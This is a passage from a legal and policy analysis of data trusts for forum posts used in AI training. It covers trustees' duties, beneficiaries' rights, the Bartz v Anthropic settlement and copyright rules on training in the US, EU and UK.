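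*Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* describes this discretion as broader than lawyers had recognised. In its *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* (2022), the Charity Commission accepted the judge's principles in full but insisted that they did not fundamentally change the law. Pension trustees may also get more discretion. The pensions magazine IPE reports that the minister Torsten Bell has promised them statutory guidance on the wider factors they may consider, though that guidance would not govern the trustees of a corpus.

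All these cases are about investing money, and the members' posts are not really an investment. A charity that owns a historic house to preserve it does not have to let it to the highest bidder. Contributors who set up a trust can likewise decide what it is for. Their deed could forbid surveillance uses, require free access for universities or allow licences only for open models, and the trustees would have to follow those terms even if they reduced income. The contributors would need to write the terms for the benefit of identifiable members or make the trust charitable, because English law rarely accepts a trust for a purpose that isn't charitable. If the deed mentions only fees, the trustees have very little room to put other aims first.

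### A filter that removes a dialect

Developers commonly filter out abusive text, but simple filters can remove far more than that. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Jesse Dodge and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl using a list of banned words. It estimated that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

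Suppose the trustees run a similar filter on their copy of the forum before they license it, and it removes 3% of all posts but 35% of those by Glaswegian members who write in Scots. This happens because the filter's list treats some of their everyday words as abuse. Models trained on the result would learn less Scots. If the trust pays members for each post it supplies, those members would also lose about a third of their fees.

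The trustees have a proper reason to remove abuse, and impartiality does not require equal removal rates. But they may never have considered the effect on Scots. Under *Pitt v Holt* (2013), a court can set aside a decision if trustees breached their duty by overlooking something relevant. Trustees who reasonably relied on apparently competent advice have not breached that duty, even if the advice was wrong. Amina studies language models, so she would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected the problem.

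A careful trustee would test the filter on a sample first and break down the results by dialect. The trustees could then try a filter that uses context, or have people check the rejected posts. If neither worked well enough, they could pay members for every post they contributed, including the ones the filter removed. They might reasonably decide to use the filter anyway, provided they had weighed the harm to the Scots writers.

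### What the deed can excuse

Most professionally drafted deeds contain an exemption clause, which protects trustees from liability for some breaches. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Armitage v Nurse* (1997). The trust held farmland for Paula Armitage, who complained that the trustees had let her mother's and grandmother's company farm it badly and had failed to ask why the land was losing value. Clause 15 of the deed made a trustee liable for a loss only if he had caused it by "his own actual fraud".

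Lord Justice Millett held that the clause was valid and covered even gross negligence. He accepted that every trust has an "irreducible core" of duties, without which there would be no trust. But he limited that core to acting honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, and excluded the duties of care, skill, prudence and diligence.

A trustee is dishonest here if she knows her actions are against the beneficiaries' interests, or does not care whether they are, even if she gains nothing herself. A trustee who deliberately breaks the terms may still be honest if she believes that this will help the beneficiaries. However, a trustee who goes ahead because the clause will protect her is reckless and loses its protection.

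Later courts have refined the rule a little. In *Walker v Stones* (2001), the court denied protection to a solicitor-trustee who sincerely held a belief that no reasonable solicitor-trustee could have held. In *Barnsley v Noble* (2016), a clause that made trustees liable only for "wilful wrongdoing" protected a trustee who did not know he was doing wrong. Courts read unclear clauses against trustees. In *Wight v Olswang* (1999), one clause protected all the trustees and another protected only the unpaid ones, so the court denied protection to the paid trustees.

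The table applies a clause like Paula's to the forum trust.

| What a trustee did | Liability without the clause | Liability with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold a licence for half its value through carelessness | Must make good the loss | None |
| Broke the deed's terms in the honest belief that it would help members | Must make good the loss | Usually none |
| Licensed the posts to her own company at a fair price | Members can have the licence set aside | The same |
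| Took a secret payment from a developer | Must hand it over | The same |
| Favoured a developer without caring whether members lost | Must make good the loss | The same |
| Mishandled the nurse's personal data | May owe her compensation | The same, because the clause does not bind her |

A trust deed can remove the trustees' duty to take reasonable care, which weakens part of the argument for data trusts. Delacroix and Lawrence prefer a trust because they think an ordinary duty of reasonable care does not protect people well enough. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to a consumer cannot exclude that duty. A contributor might therefore have more protection against carelessness from an ordinary service than from a trust, unless her agreement with the trustees also counts as a contract for services. Parliament has barred pension trustees from excluding liability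 for careless investment, and a data trust that recruits the public through a web form could voluntarily adopt a similar limit.

### Who has to prove a breach

Delacroix and Lawrence also claim that a trust reverses the burden of proof, a claim that English law supports only in part. They write that if a beneficiary sues, the trustees must show that they acted with proper impartiality, prudence, transparency and loyalty.

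A beneficiary who complains of carelessness normally has to prove both the breach and the loss. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), Georgina Nestle inherited a family trust fund worth about £269,000 and argued that competent investment would have made it worth more than £1 million. The Court of Appeal found that the bank had misunderstood its powers and failed to review the investments regularly, but she lost because she could not prove that a prudent trustee would have done better. Forum members who thought a licence too cheap would find loss even harder to prove, since developers rarely publish what they pay for text.

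The burden of proof moves to the trustee in disputes about loyalty and money. A trustee who has made a profit must show that the beneficiaries gave informed consent, and one who has paid out trust money must justify the payment. Trustees who ask a court to approve a decision must also make their case. In *Tamlin v Edgar* (2011), the High Court judge required full and frank disclosure from such trustees and said the court was not a rubber stamp. But these trustees have chosen to go to court. Delacroix and Lawrence are therefore right about the burden of proof in disputes over secret profits and missing money, but largely wrong about it in disputes over bad bargains and unfair filters.

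### Information fiduciaries

Balkin's proposal would put duties on the companies that already have people's data, rather than on independent trustees. He compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, whose clients must reveal private information to get help and cannot easily check how it is used. Such companies would become "information fiduciaries" with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Part of the proposal's appeal is that courts accept that a lawyer cannot publish a client's secrets, even though the First Amendment makes it hard for American law to restrict what companies do with information.

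Delacroix and Lawrence's main objection is the conflict between users' and shareholders' interests. Lina Khan and David Pozen develop it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a company registered in Delaware, as many large American ones are, already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen doubt that they could also be loyal to users when the company earns its money from advertising that depends on watching those users. Doctors, who are also fiduciaries, do not usually earn more by keeping their patients ill. Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as competition law.

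Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors who obeyed it would not be betraying shareholders, and companies would have to find other ways to make money. He thought governments could use competition law as well.

That is a good answer to the argument from company law, since directors already obey many laws that reduce profits. It is a weaker answer to Delacroix and Lawrence, who doubt that a company will look after people whose data it wants to exploit. A court could punish the clearest betrayals, but it could not supervise every decision about a training corpus.

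The proposal also protects too few people. As Delacroix and Lawrence point out, it covers only those who already have a contract with the company. The forum's contributors have no contract with a developer that scraped their thread. Balkin wants fiduciary duties to follow data when one company passes it to another. That could help contributors if the forum sold their posts to a developer, but not if a crawler copied them from the public page.

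*Unravelling the Gordian Knot for Data Trusts* (Ho, 2023) argues that courts should decide case by case whether a fiduciary relationship exists, rather than treat all online companies as fiduciaries. Ho prefers this approach to a traditional trust in both American and English law. The UK Supreme Court's later decision in *Hopcraft* makes the approach harder to defend in English law, especially when the developer has never dealt with the contributors.

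Independent trustees avoid the conflict with shareholders, though they can still have conflicts of their own, as Amina's grant shows. A contributor can also cite the deed in which the trustees accepted their duties.

### Trustees as data controllers

Data protection law places most of its duties on the controller, the person who decides why and how to use personal data. Delacroix and Lawrence say that whether trustees are controllers depends on how a trust operates, but they do not pursue the question.

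The forum's trustees would certainly be controllers of their membership list, which connects real names to usernames. They would also be controllers of the personal data in the posts, including the nurse's name, because they keep a copy of the posts and decide who receives it. Trustees who held only copyrights and never had a copy of the text would have a better argument that the developer alone was the controller. But in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation running a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook of its visitors' data, although it received only anonymous statistics. The court's reason was that the organisation had helped to decide what data Facebook collected. Trustees who wrote detailed terms for what a developer could do with members' personal data might be joint controllers for the same reason.

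A controller owes duties to everyone whose data it uses, whether or not they belong to the trust. If the nurse asks the trustees to erase her name, they cannot refuse on the grounds that the post earns money for its author. Their loyalty to members is limited by the law, as Balkin said of directors' loyalty to shareholders.

### Personal liability and insurance

A trust is not a legal person, so nobody can sue "the forum trust". The three trustees would be the data controllers, sign the licences and answer for breaches with their own money. They could reduce this personal risk by appointing a company as sole trustee, but the members might then have a claim only against a company with few assets.

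Trustees who are all in breach are each liable for the whole loss, and leaving the work to others is no defence. In *Bahin v Hughes* (1886), Miss Hughes ran a trust while her co-trustees left everything to her. The court held them as liable for the loss as she was and did not make her reimburse them. The retired moderator could therefore lose his savings over a licence he never read. A court can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused, but the moderator could not rely on that.

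Trustees can take properly incurred expenses from the trust fund, but this helps little if the fund consists of copyrights and a small bank balance. The lack of money also affects the members. Delacroix and Lawrence note that strict duties may achieve little if a trustee cannot pay for the harm that careless data management causes. They ask whether data trustees should carry liability insurance and who should pay for it. They also ask whether the state should fund data trustees, as it funds doctors, and whether a regulator should set their training requirements and a code of conduct.

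Under English law, charity trustees can generally use charity money to insure themselves against honest mistakes. The trustees of a private trust should make sure the deed lets them use trust money for this, because the policy benefits them personally. If the policy cost £25,000 a year, each of the 50,000 members would pay 50p a year.

The exemption clause has to take account of the insurance. Suppose the trustees carelessly sell a licence worth £1 million for £600,000. With no exemption clause, they owe the trust £400,000, and the insurer can pay it. With a clause like Paula Armitage's, they owe nothing for an honest mistake, so the insurer pays nothing and the members bear the loss after paying the premiums. A better deed would make the trustees liable for carelessness up to the amount of their insurance.

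## Who the beneficiaries would be and what they could enforce

In a private trust, the beneficiaries normally enforce the trustees' duties, so a court has to be able to tell who the beneficiaries are. The forum trust's 50,000 members are easy to identify because each signed a form. There is no such record of the people whose text is in a scraped corpus.

### Lists and classes

A deed must identify its beneficiaries more precisely if it fixes their shares. If everyone gets an equal share, the trustees must be able to list every beneficiary, because they cannot calculate a share without knowing how many people there are. They do not have to know where everyone lives. If a known beneficiary cannot be found, a court can let the trustees distribute the money as if he were dead. But on a large forum, the trustees might be unable to complete the list because they could not tell whether two accounts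 belonged to the same person.

In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose which members of a class will benefit and by how much. Courts used to require a complete list of the members for these trusts too, until the House of Lords dropped the requirement, by three votes to two, in *McPhail v Doulton* (1971). Bertram Baden had set up a fund for an engineering company's staff and former staff and their relatives and dependants, and nobody could have listed all the relatives. The majority held that the trust could be valid if a court could say that any given person "is or is not" a member of the class.

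Lord Wilberforce distinguished unclear wording, which can defeat a trust, from a lack of evidence, which usually does not. When the case returned to the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sachs said that anyone who could not prove he was in the class should be treated as outside it.

A trust for "everyone who has written on the web" would probably fail because it is unclear whether that covers a star rating, a private letter that somebody else put online, or a page that a chatbot wrote on request. A lawyer could define the beneficiaries more clearly as "every living person who wrote a passage of at least 50 words in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive". A court could apply that definition to Priya in a few minutes. It could also apply it to boilerdave47, who would get nothing if he could not prove that the posts were his.

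### The inhabitants of West Yorkshire

A clearly defined class of beneficiaries can still be too wide. Lord Wilberforce warned that a very large class might make a trust "administratively unworkable", and tentatively suggested the residents of Greater London as an example.

In *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council* (1986), the High Court applied the warning. The council, which Parliament was about to abolish, had put £400,000 in trust for "any or all or some of the inhabitants" of the county. The trustees had 11 months to spend it on aims such as relieving unemployment, helping young people and explaining what abolition would mean. The county had about 2.5 million inhabitants, so an equal share would have been 16p. Lord Justice Lloyd held that a trust with so many potential beneficiaries could not work.

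A billion web authors would be 400 times as many people, so a discretionary trust for all of them would almost certainly fail. Trustees must also survey the range of possible beneficiaries before choosing among them, and a court must be able to take over if they do not. A judge would have no sensible basis for choosing between, for example, a Finnish recipe blogger and a Kenyan football fan.

A trust can have millions of beneficiaries if it has a register of them and a formula for calculating their shares. Nest, a British workplace pension scheme, is a trust with more than 13 million members, about five times the population of West Yorkshire. Its trustee knows who the members are and how much each has saved. The trustee of a trust for web authors would not know who the authors were or what each had contributed.

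One way to avoid the problem is to give the trustees a power, but not a duty, to benefit people. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1982), Sir Robert Megarry accepted that trustees could have a power to benefit anyone in the world apart from a few excluded people. The forum trust could therefore exist for its 50,000 members and also allow the trustees to pay other web authors. Those authors could not demand payment, but could insist only that the trustees consider from time to time whether to use the power, and act honestly if they used it.

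### Information and accounts

Beneficiaries cannot enforce a trust if they do not know what the trustees are doing. The leading case on their access to documents is *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), an appeal from the Isle of Man to the Privy Council. Vitali Schmidt had helped set up two trusts. After he died, his son Vadim asked the trustees for accounts and other documents, and they replied that Vadim was merely someone they had a power to pay. The Privy Council held that a person in that position can ask a court for disclosure, but that no beneficiary has an automatic right to it. The court weighs the request against other people's confidentiality and interests. English judges have followed the decision.

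In practice, a member with a fixed share would nearly always get the accounts, which *Armitage v Nurse* had treated as every beneficiary's right. A licence agreement would be harder to obtain. If Priya asked to read the trust's contract with a developer, the trustees might reasonably withhold the price, since a figure known to 50,000 people would soon reach the developer's competitors. Under *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1965), trustees can also usually withhold their reasons for a discretionary decision. The Scots writers might therefore obtain the figures on what the filter removed but not the minutes of the meeting that approved it. Contributors who want more openness should write it into the terms of the deed, for instance by requiring the trustees to publish a summary of every licence.

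A beneficiary can also ask a court for an account, in which the trustees must show what they received and what they did with it. The court disallows any payment that the deed did not authorise and orders the trustees to restore the money.

However, trustees restore the loss to the trust, not to the person who sued. If they carelessly sell a £1 million licence for £600,000, a member who sues and wins recovers £400,000 for the trust, of which her share is £8. If she loses, she will probably have to pay the trustees' legal costs. She can sue on behalf of all the members with the same interest, and a court may let her take her costs from the fund, but somebody still has to take the risk of starting the case.

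A member would have little control over a claim against a developer. If a developer breaks its licence, the trustees have the right to sue. A member can sue in their place only in special circumstances, such as when a conflict of interest has stopped the trustees from acting.

### Replacing trustees and ending the trust

A court can remove a trustee, but members cannot dismiss her just because they dislike her decisions. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the Privy Council made the beneficiaries' welfare the main consideration in removing a trustee. Hostility between a trustee and the beneficiaries is not enough to justify removal unless it interferes with running the trust.

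The Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996, which also covers trusts of other property, lets beneficiaries direct a trustee to retire and name a successor without going to court. They can do this only if the deed gives nobody the job of choosing trustees. They must also all be adults with mental capacity, be entitled together to the whole benefit, and all agree. These conditions suit three sisters who have inherited a house, but in the forum trust one member who did not reply to the email could block the change.

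Adult beneficiaries of sound mind who are together entitled to all the trust property can agree to end the trust, whatever the settlor wanted. The rule comes from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). Richard Wright had left £2,000 of East India stock in trust for Daniel Vautier, with the dividends to build up until Vautier was 25. Vautier asked for everything when he turned 21. Nobody else had any interest in the stock, so the court allowed the transfer.

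Among 50,000 members, somebody is bound to be under 18, untraceable or opposed to a proposed change. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a court can agree to changes on behalf of children, but it cannot overrule an adult who refuses.

Whether one member can leave depends on how the deed divides the property. If the trustees hold each member's copyrights separately for that member, Priya is the only beneficiary of her own posts and can demand them back at any time, as Vautier demanded his stock. If the deed pools everything, she has a fifty-thousandth of the benefit of about 10 million posts and no special claim to the ones she wrote. Courts often let a beneficiary take a fixed share of cash early, but copyrights do not divide like cash. In a pooled trust she would need an exit clause like the one in *Crosstown*, which returns the copyright to a contributor who gives notice.

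### Leaving with half a post

Leaving a trust is harder when several people produced the text. Delacroix and Lawrence notice the same problem with household devices that record everyone in the home, and they let each trust decide how to separate the data when one person leaves.

Suppose Owen has now joined the trust and Grace wants to leave. While the trustees hold both shares of the copyright in the post Owen and Grace wrote together, they can license it alone. If they return Grace's share, they keep Owen's, and neither she nor the trustees can license the post without the other's agreement. Her departure can therefore keep Owen's words from being licensed as well as her own.

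Quotations cause a similar problem. If Tom's reply quotes three sentences of Priya's and she leaves, the trustees may have to cut those sentences before they license his reply again, and the remaining text might answer a question that no longer appears.

A deed could reduce the damage by letting existing licences run to their end date and stopping only new ones. It could also keep a joint post in the trust until all its authors had asked to withdraw it, provided they had accepted that rule when they joined. This would protect Owen's income but restrict Grace's freedom to leave. That trade-off seems fair for a technical guide, but if the post describes somebody's illness, it would be better to let either author withdraw it.

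### Adding a vote

A beneficiary can make trustees obey the deed but cannot tell them how to use the discretion it gives them. In *Re Brockbank* (1948), the beneficiaries wanted a bank as their new trustee and one of the existing trustees refused. The judge said that the beneficiaries could end the trust if they all agreed, but could not keep it going and make the trustees' decisions for them. The 1996 Act has since changed the rule about appointments, but the wider principle remains. Shareholders can remove a board by majority vote, but beneficiaries can remove trustees that way only if the deed allows it.

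Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust choose how much to involve its members. Its terms could require the trustees to consult and deliberate with members continuously, which would make it resemble a co-operative with stricter duties. Other trusts might involve their members less, or adopt default principles written by a public body.

The most familiar method is to elect some of the trustees. British pension law generally requires that members nominate at least a third of a scheme's trustees, which in the forum trust would be one of the three seats. An elected trustee still owes loyalty to all members, including those who voted for someone else. The union's trustees in *Cowan v Scargill* lost because they put the union's policy ahead of that duty. Turnout may also be low. If 2,000 of the 50,000 members vote, 1,001 people can choose the trustee.

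An assembly of randomly chosen members would not depend on who bothers to vote, and it could give people time to learn how training works before deciding anything. But it would be expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people in 2020, had a budget of about £520,000, which is more than three years of the forum trust's income from three ordinary licences at £50,000 each. A smaller assembly could meet online once a year to advise on questions such as whether to allow military uses. The deed would have to say whether the assembly's decisions were binding, because trustees who merely followed its advice would not be making their own decision.

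Lastly, the deed could appoint a protector, someone other than a trustee who has powers over the trustees, such as vetoing an exclusive licence or dismissing a trustee. A protector can act within a week, which 50,000 people cannot do. The deed should say how much discretion the protector has in using the veto, because courts have disagreed. In 2021 a court in Bermuda held that a protector should only check that the trustees' decision was a proper one, while a court in Jersey held that a protector should use his or her own judgement. If the developer that paid to set up the trust chooses the protector, the members may gain very little from having one.

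### Trusts for a purpose

Contributors could avoid the need for a list of beneficiaries by setting up a trust for a purpose. The usual objection in English law is that somebody must be able to ask a court to enforce a trust, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could do so. The West Yorkshire council's scheme failed as a purpose trust for this reason. Charitable trusts are the main exception because the Attorney General can enforce them on the public's behalf.

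A charity could, for example, preserve everyday written English and Scots and supply it for education and research. It could charge developers for access and spend the fees on that work. It would have to benefit the public, so it could not exist to pay its contributors, though it could buy text at a fair price. Its main aim also could not be to change the law on AI training, because English courts do not accept political purposes as charitable.

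The Charity Commission would do most of the supervision. It can open an inquiry, suspend trustees and appoint a manager to run a charity. A contributor unhappy with the trustees could complain to the Commission. She could go to court herself only if she had a greater interest in the charity than the general public has, which having once given it a few posts might not establish, and she would usually need the Commission's permission as well.

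Some other places, including Jersey, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, allow trusts for non-charitable purposes. Instead of a beneficiary, these trusts have an enforcer, whose job is to hold the trustees to the deed. The Cayman version, known as a STAR trust after the 1997 law that introduced it, can benefit people as well as purposes, but those people cannot enforce it unless they are also enforcers. A developer could therefore set up a STAR trust to benefit every web author without giving any of them the right to sue. English courts generally recognise foreign trusts, but it is less certain how they would treat one with no beneficiaries.

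| | Members' trust | English charity | Cayman STAR trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list or workable class needed | Yes | No | No |
| Who can take the trustees to court | Any member | The Attorney General or the Charity Commission; sometimes an interested person | The enforcer |
| Payment to people because they contributed | Yes | No | If the deed allows it |
| A contributor's access to the accounts | Nearly always | The latest accounts, like anyone else who asks | Only what the deed gives |
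| Ending the trust and dividing the property | If all the members agree | No | No, unless the deed allows it |

Someone who wants her posts to support research, and does not expect to be paid or to take them back, loses little by choosing the charity. Someone who wants to bargain with developers needs the members' trust. The STAR trust suits the person who sets it up much better than the people it names. (A statute could also define a class that private settlors cannot, such as the population of a whole country.)

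### The Anthropic settlement, shared out

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued on behalf of the owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement is one of the largest payments so far from a developer to people whose text it copied.

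Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors covers 482,460 books, or about $3,109 each before costs. Owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April. The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two firms she left out are appealing that part of the order.

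The first instalment, $2,203.56 a book, was due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic must pay the rest into the fund within 30 days of its stock market flotation in mid-November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates the second instalment at about $930, which would bring the total to a little over $3,000 a book. An author with a current publisher normally gets half of that, and co-authors share the author's half.

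A fund the size of the *Bartz* settlement, $1.5 billion, would give a billion web authors $1.50 each. Paying each of them $3,000 would take $3 trillion. Legal fees in the same proportion as in *Bartz* would take 10 cents of each author's $1.50, and finding the authors would cost far more. The *Bartz* administrator expected to spend about $15 million and sent notices to 594,945 people, or roughly $25 a person. At that rate, reaching a billion people would cost $25 billion, about 17 times the fund. Software could do it for much less, but even 50 cents a person would use up a third of the money.

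Sharing the $1.5 billion by length would not help Priya either. Spread evenly over a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, the size DeepSeek reports, it would pay about 19 cents for the whole forum thread and just under a cent for a 200-token post.

These sums are probably too high for web authors, because the *Bartz* settlement did not set a price for training text. It was about pirated copies, and the judge who first heard the case had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Anthropic also told the court that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. The payment was so high because American law sets minimum damages, usually $750 a work, for copyrights registered in time. The settlement pays four times that minimum. Forum members almost never register their posts, and English law has no such minimum.

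The case shows how much a payout depends on a good list. Only books with an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely copyright registration could qualify, and the court closed the list before anyone was paid. The administrator used publishers' records, authors' organisations and commercial databases to get notices to people connected with 99.5% of the books. Even so, some notices were ineffective. One author, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, told the court that she had not been able to understand hers. The judge let her and her nephew, who was her co-author, leave the settlement after the deadline.

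A class action can also bind people who never reply, which a trust of their copyrights cannot. Owners who neither filed a claim nor opted out of the settlement have still given up their legal claims over the listed books. Valid opt-outs covered only 1,802 books. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, if a book's owners disagree about how to split the money, it will be paid in a later round, and a court-appointed special master can decide the dispute. A data trust could copy that arrangement for joint posts, with equal shares unless the authors say otherwise.

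Each member of the forum trust would receive only a little more than each of the billion web authors. Three ordinary licences would bring in £150,000 a year, or £3 per member, and insurance would cost 50p of that. It might make more sense to spend the money on something the members share, such as keeping the forum online or paying a lawyer to deal with developers that copy it without permission. The trustees could do this only if the deed allowed it, so contributors would have to decide this before anyone joined expecting to be paid.

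### People outside the trust

The most substantial objections to the *Bartz* settlement came from people outside it, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Some had never registered their books. The court declined to hear these objectors because the settlement left their claims intact. Similarly, a person outside a trust can still enforce any rights she has, but she cannot challenge a bad decision by the trustees.

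In Porcaro's example of the patient registry, a model could affect people who had never joined. He considers this a basic flaw in using trusts to protect people from misuse of data, because a trust cannot confine the effects of its decisions to its beneficiaries. A model trained on text could have similar effects. He mentions research on predicting Alzheimer's disease from the way people write, and an employer could use such a model to screen job applicants. If the forum's trustees licensed their members' posts to build one, its predictions would also affect people who had never heard of the forum. The members would not be safe either, because employers could screen them with a model trained on another group's text.

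He draws on the American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who distinguishes two relationships that data creates. The first is between a person and the company that collects her data, and the second is between that person and everybody who resembles her in some way, since a company uses what it learns about one person to make decisions about the others. Viljoen argues that giving individuals more control over their own data addresses only the first relationship. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate, because they can consider everyone affected.

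The best reply is that trusts were never meant to do this alone. Delacroix and Lawrence say that public law must limit what any trust may choose, and they suggest a rule that could apply to all trusts, such as a duty to share certain health data. Parliament could also forbid a use regardless of who supplied the text. The objection also applies to individual consent and to developers that scrape pages without asking anyone. A trust at least gives someone the job of considering a proposed use before the text is handed over.

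The deed can go further. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine a person placing her genetic data in a family trust for the benefit of her children or other relatives, because her genes reveal something about them too. They think the idea might suit other data that concerns several people. The forum trust could likewise make people named in its posts beneficiaries, which would give the nurse a right to have the trustees consider her interests. People who merely resemble the members could not be beneficiaries, because nobody could define the class. But the deed could forbid licences for job screening, and any member could enforce that ban against the trustees.

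This answers the claim that trusts are useless to outsiders, but not Porcaro's main point. The ban would restrict only developers that needed a licence from this trust. If another forum's trustees licensed similar posts without the ban, a developer could still build the screening model, and rejected applicants would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

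## What a trust could enforce against model developers

The forum trust's members wrote about 10 million posts, and the trustees hold the copyright in most of them. A developer has a reason to buy a licence only if copying the posts without one would break the law, or if the trustees can supply something that a crawler cannot collect. Whether unlicensed copying would break the law depends mainly on where the developer makes its copies.

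### Training without a licence

American courts excuse some unlicensed copying as fair use, after considering the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He thought unlicensed training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with similar works. Meta still won because the 13 authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this harm.

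The first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came in September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service.

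Madigan (2026) argues for copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Ross's tool answered lawyers with passages from court opinions, so it wrote nothing new (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). It also competed directly with Westlaw, and the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges for protecting the headnotes at all.

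Forum members would find it hard to show a lost market, because they give their posts away. The forum may well lose visitors. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But losing visitors mainly reduces the platform's advertising revenue.

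The members could instead point to lost licence fees. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count fees for training, because doing so would assume that authors had a right to charge them, but the trial judge in the Ross case did count a potential market for training data. A trust that had already sold several licences would give a court better evidence that such a market exists.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved the right. For text on public web pages, the owner must normally make this reservation in a machine-readable way.

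*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general advising the court, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles. He still thought that the mining exception generally covers training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His advice does not bind the judges. He also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

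If he is right, the trustees have something to sell in the EU only after a valid opt-out. As copyright owners they are entitled to opt out, but the platform controls robots.txt. Adding an opt-out sentence to every post might not be enough, because in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court held that a photo agency's ban, written in ordinary English, had not been machine-readable in 2021.

The UK's much narrower exception covers computational analysis only for non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that copies the posts in Britain probably needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out, but by March 2026 it no longer preferred that option. In *AI and copyright* (2026), an October letter to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, the House of Commons committee chair Caroline Dinenage points out that the government has yet to say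 what regulation it intends. She also asks which minister is now responsible for AI and copyright.

The trustees also need to know who has copied the posts. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament, Phelan asks for a law that would make developers disclose the copyright works they train on. In August 2026 the government replied only that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of a wider review.

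| Where the developer copies the posts | Does it need the trustees' permission? |
|---|---|
| United States | Probably not, if it obtained the posts lawfully, but the law is unsettled |
| European Union | Probably only if there is a valid opt-out |
| United Kingdom, for a commercial model | Probably yes |
| United Kingdom, for non-commercial research | No, if it has lawful access |

### Training somewhere else

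A developer that dislikes the British rule can train in another country. Singapore allows commercial text analysis without an opt-out, and a contract cannot override that permission. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports a leaked Australian plan for an exemption with an opt-out.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. It then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a downloadable model could be an "article" under that rule, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures.

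Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the High Court's decision stands, a developer can train on the forum in Singapore and offer the model in Britain without owing the trustees anything, provided the model does not contain their members' posts.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to its preamble, the duty should apply wherever they train their models. Regulators enforce it, so the trustees could report a developer but could not use the Act to claim a licence fee.

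### What a developer loses by doing without the posts

Even where the law requires permission, a developer can train on other text instead. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing on largely unlicensed text. But those Llama models date from 2023, and the new models performed well below Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

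The Common Pile includes posts from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Members agree to an open licence whenever they post. If they later assigned their copyright to a trust, the trustees could not withdraw the licence from a developer that complied with its conditions.

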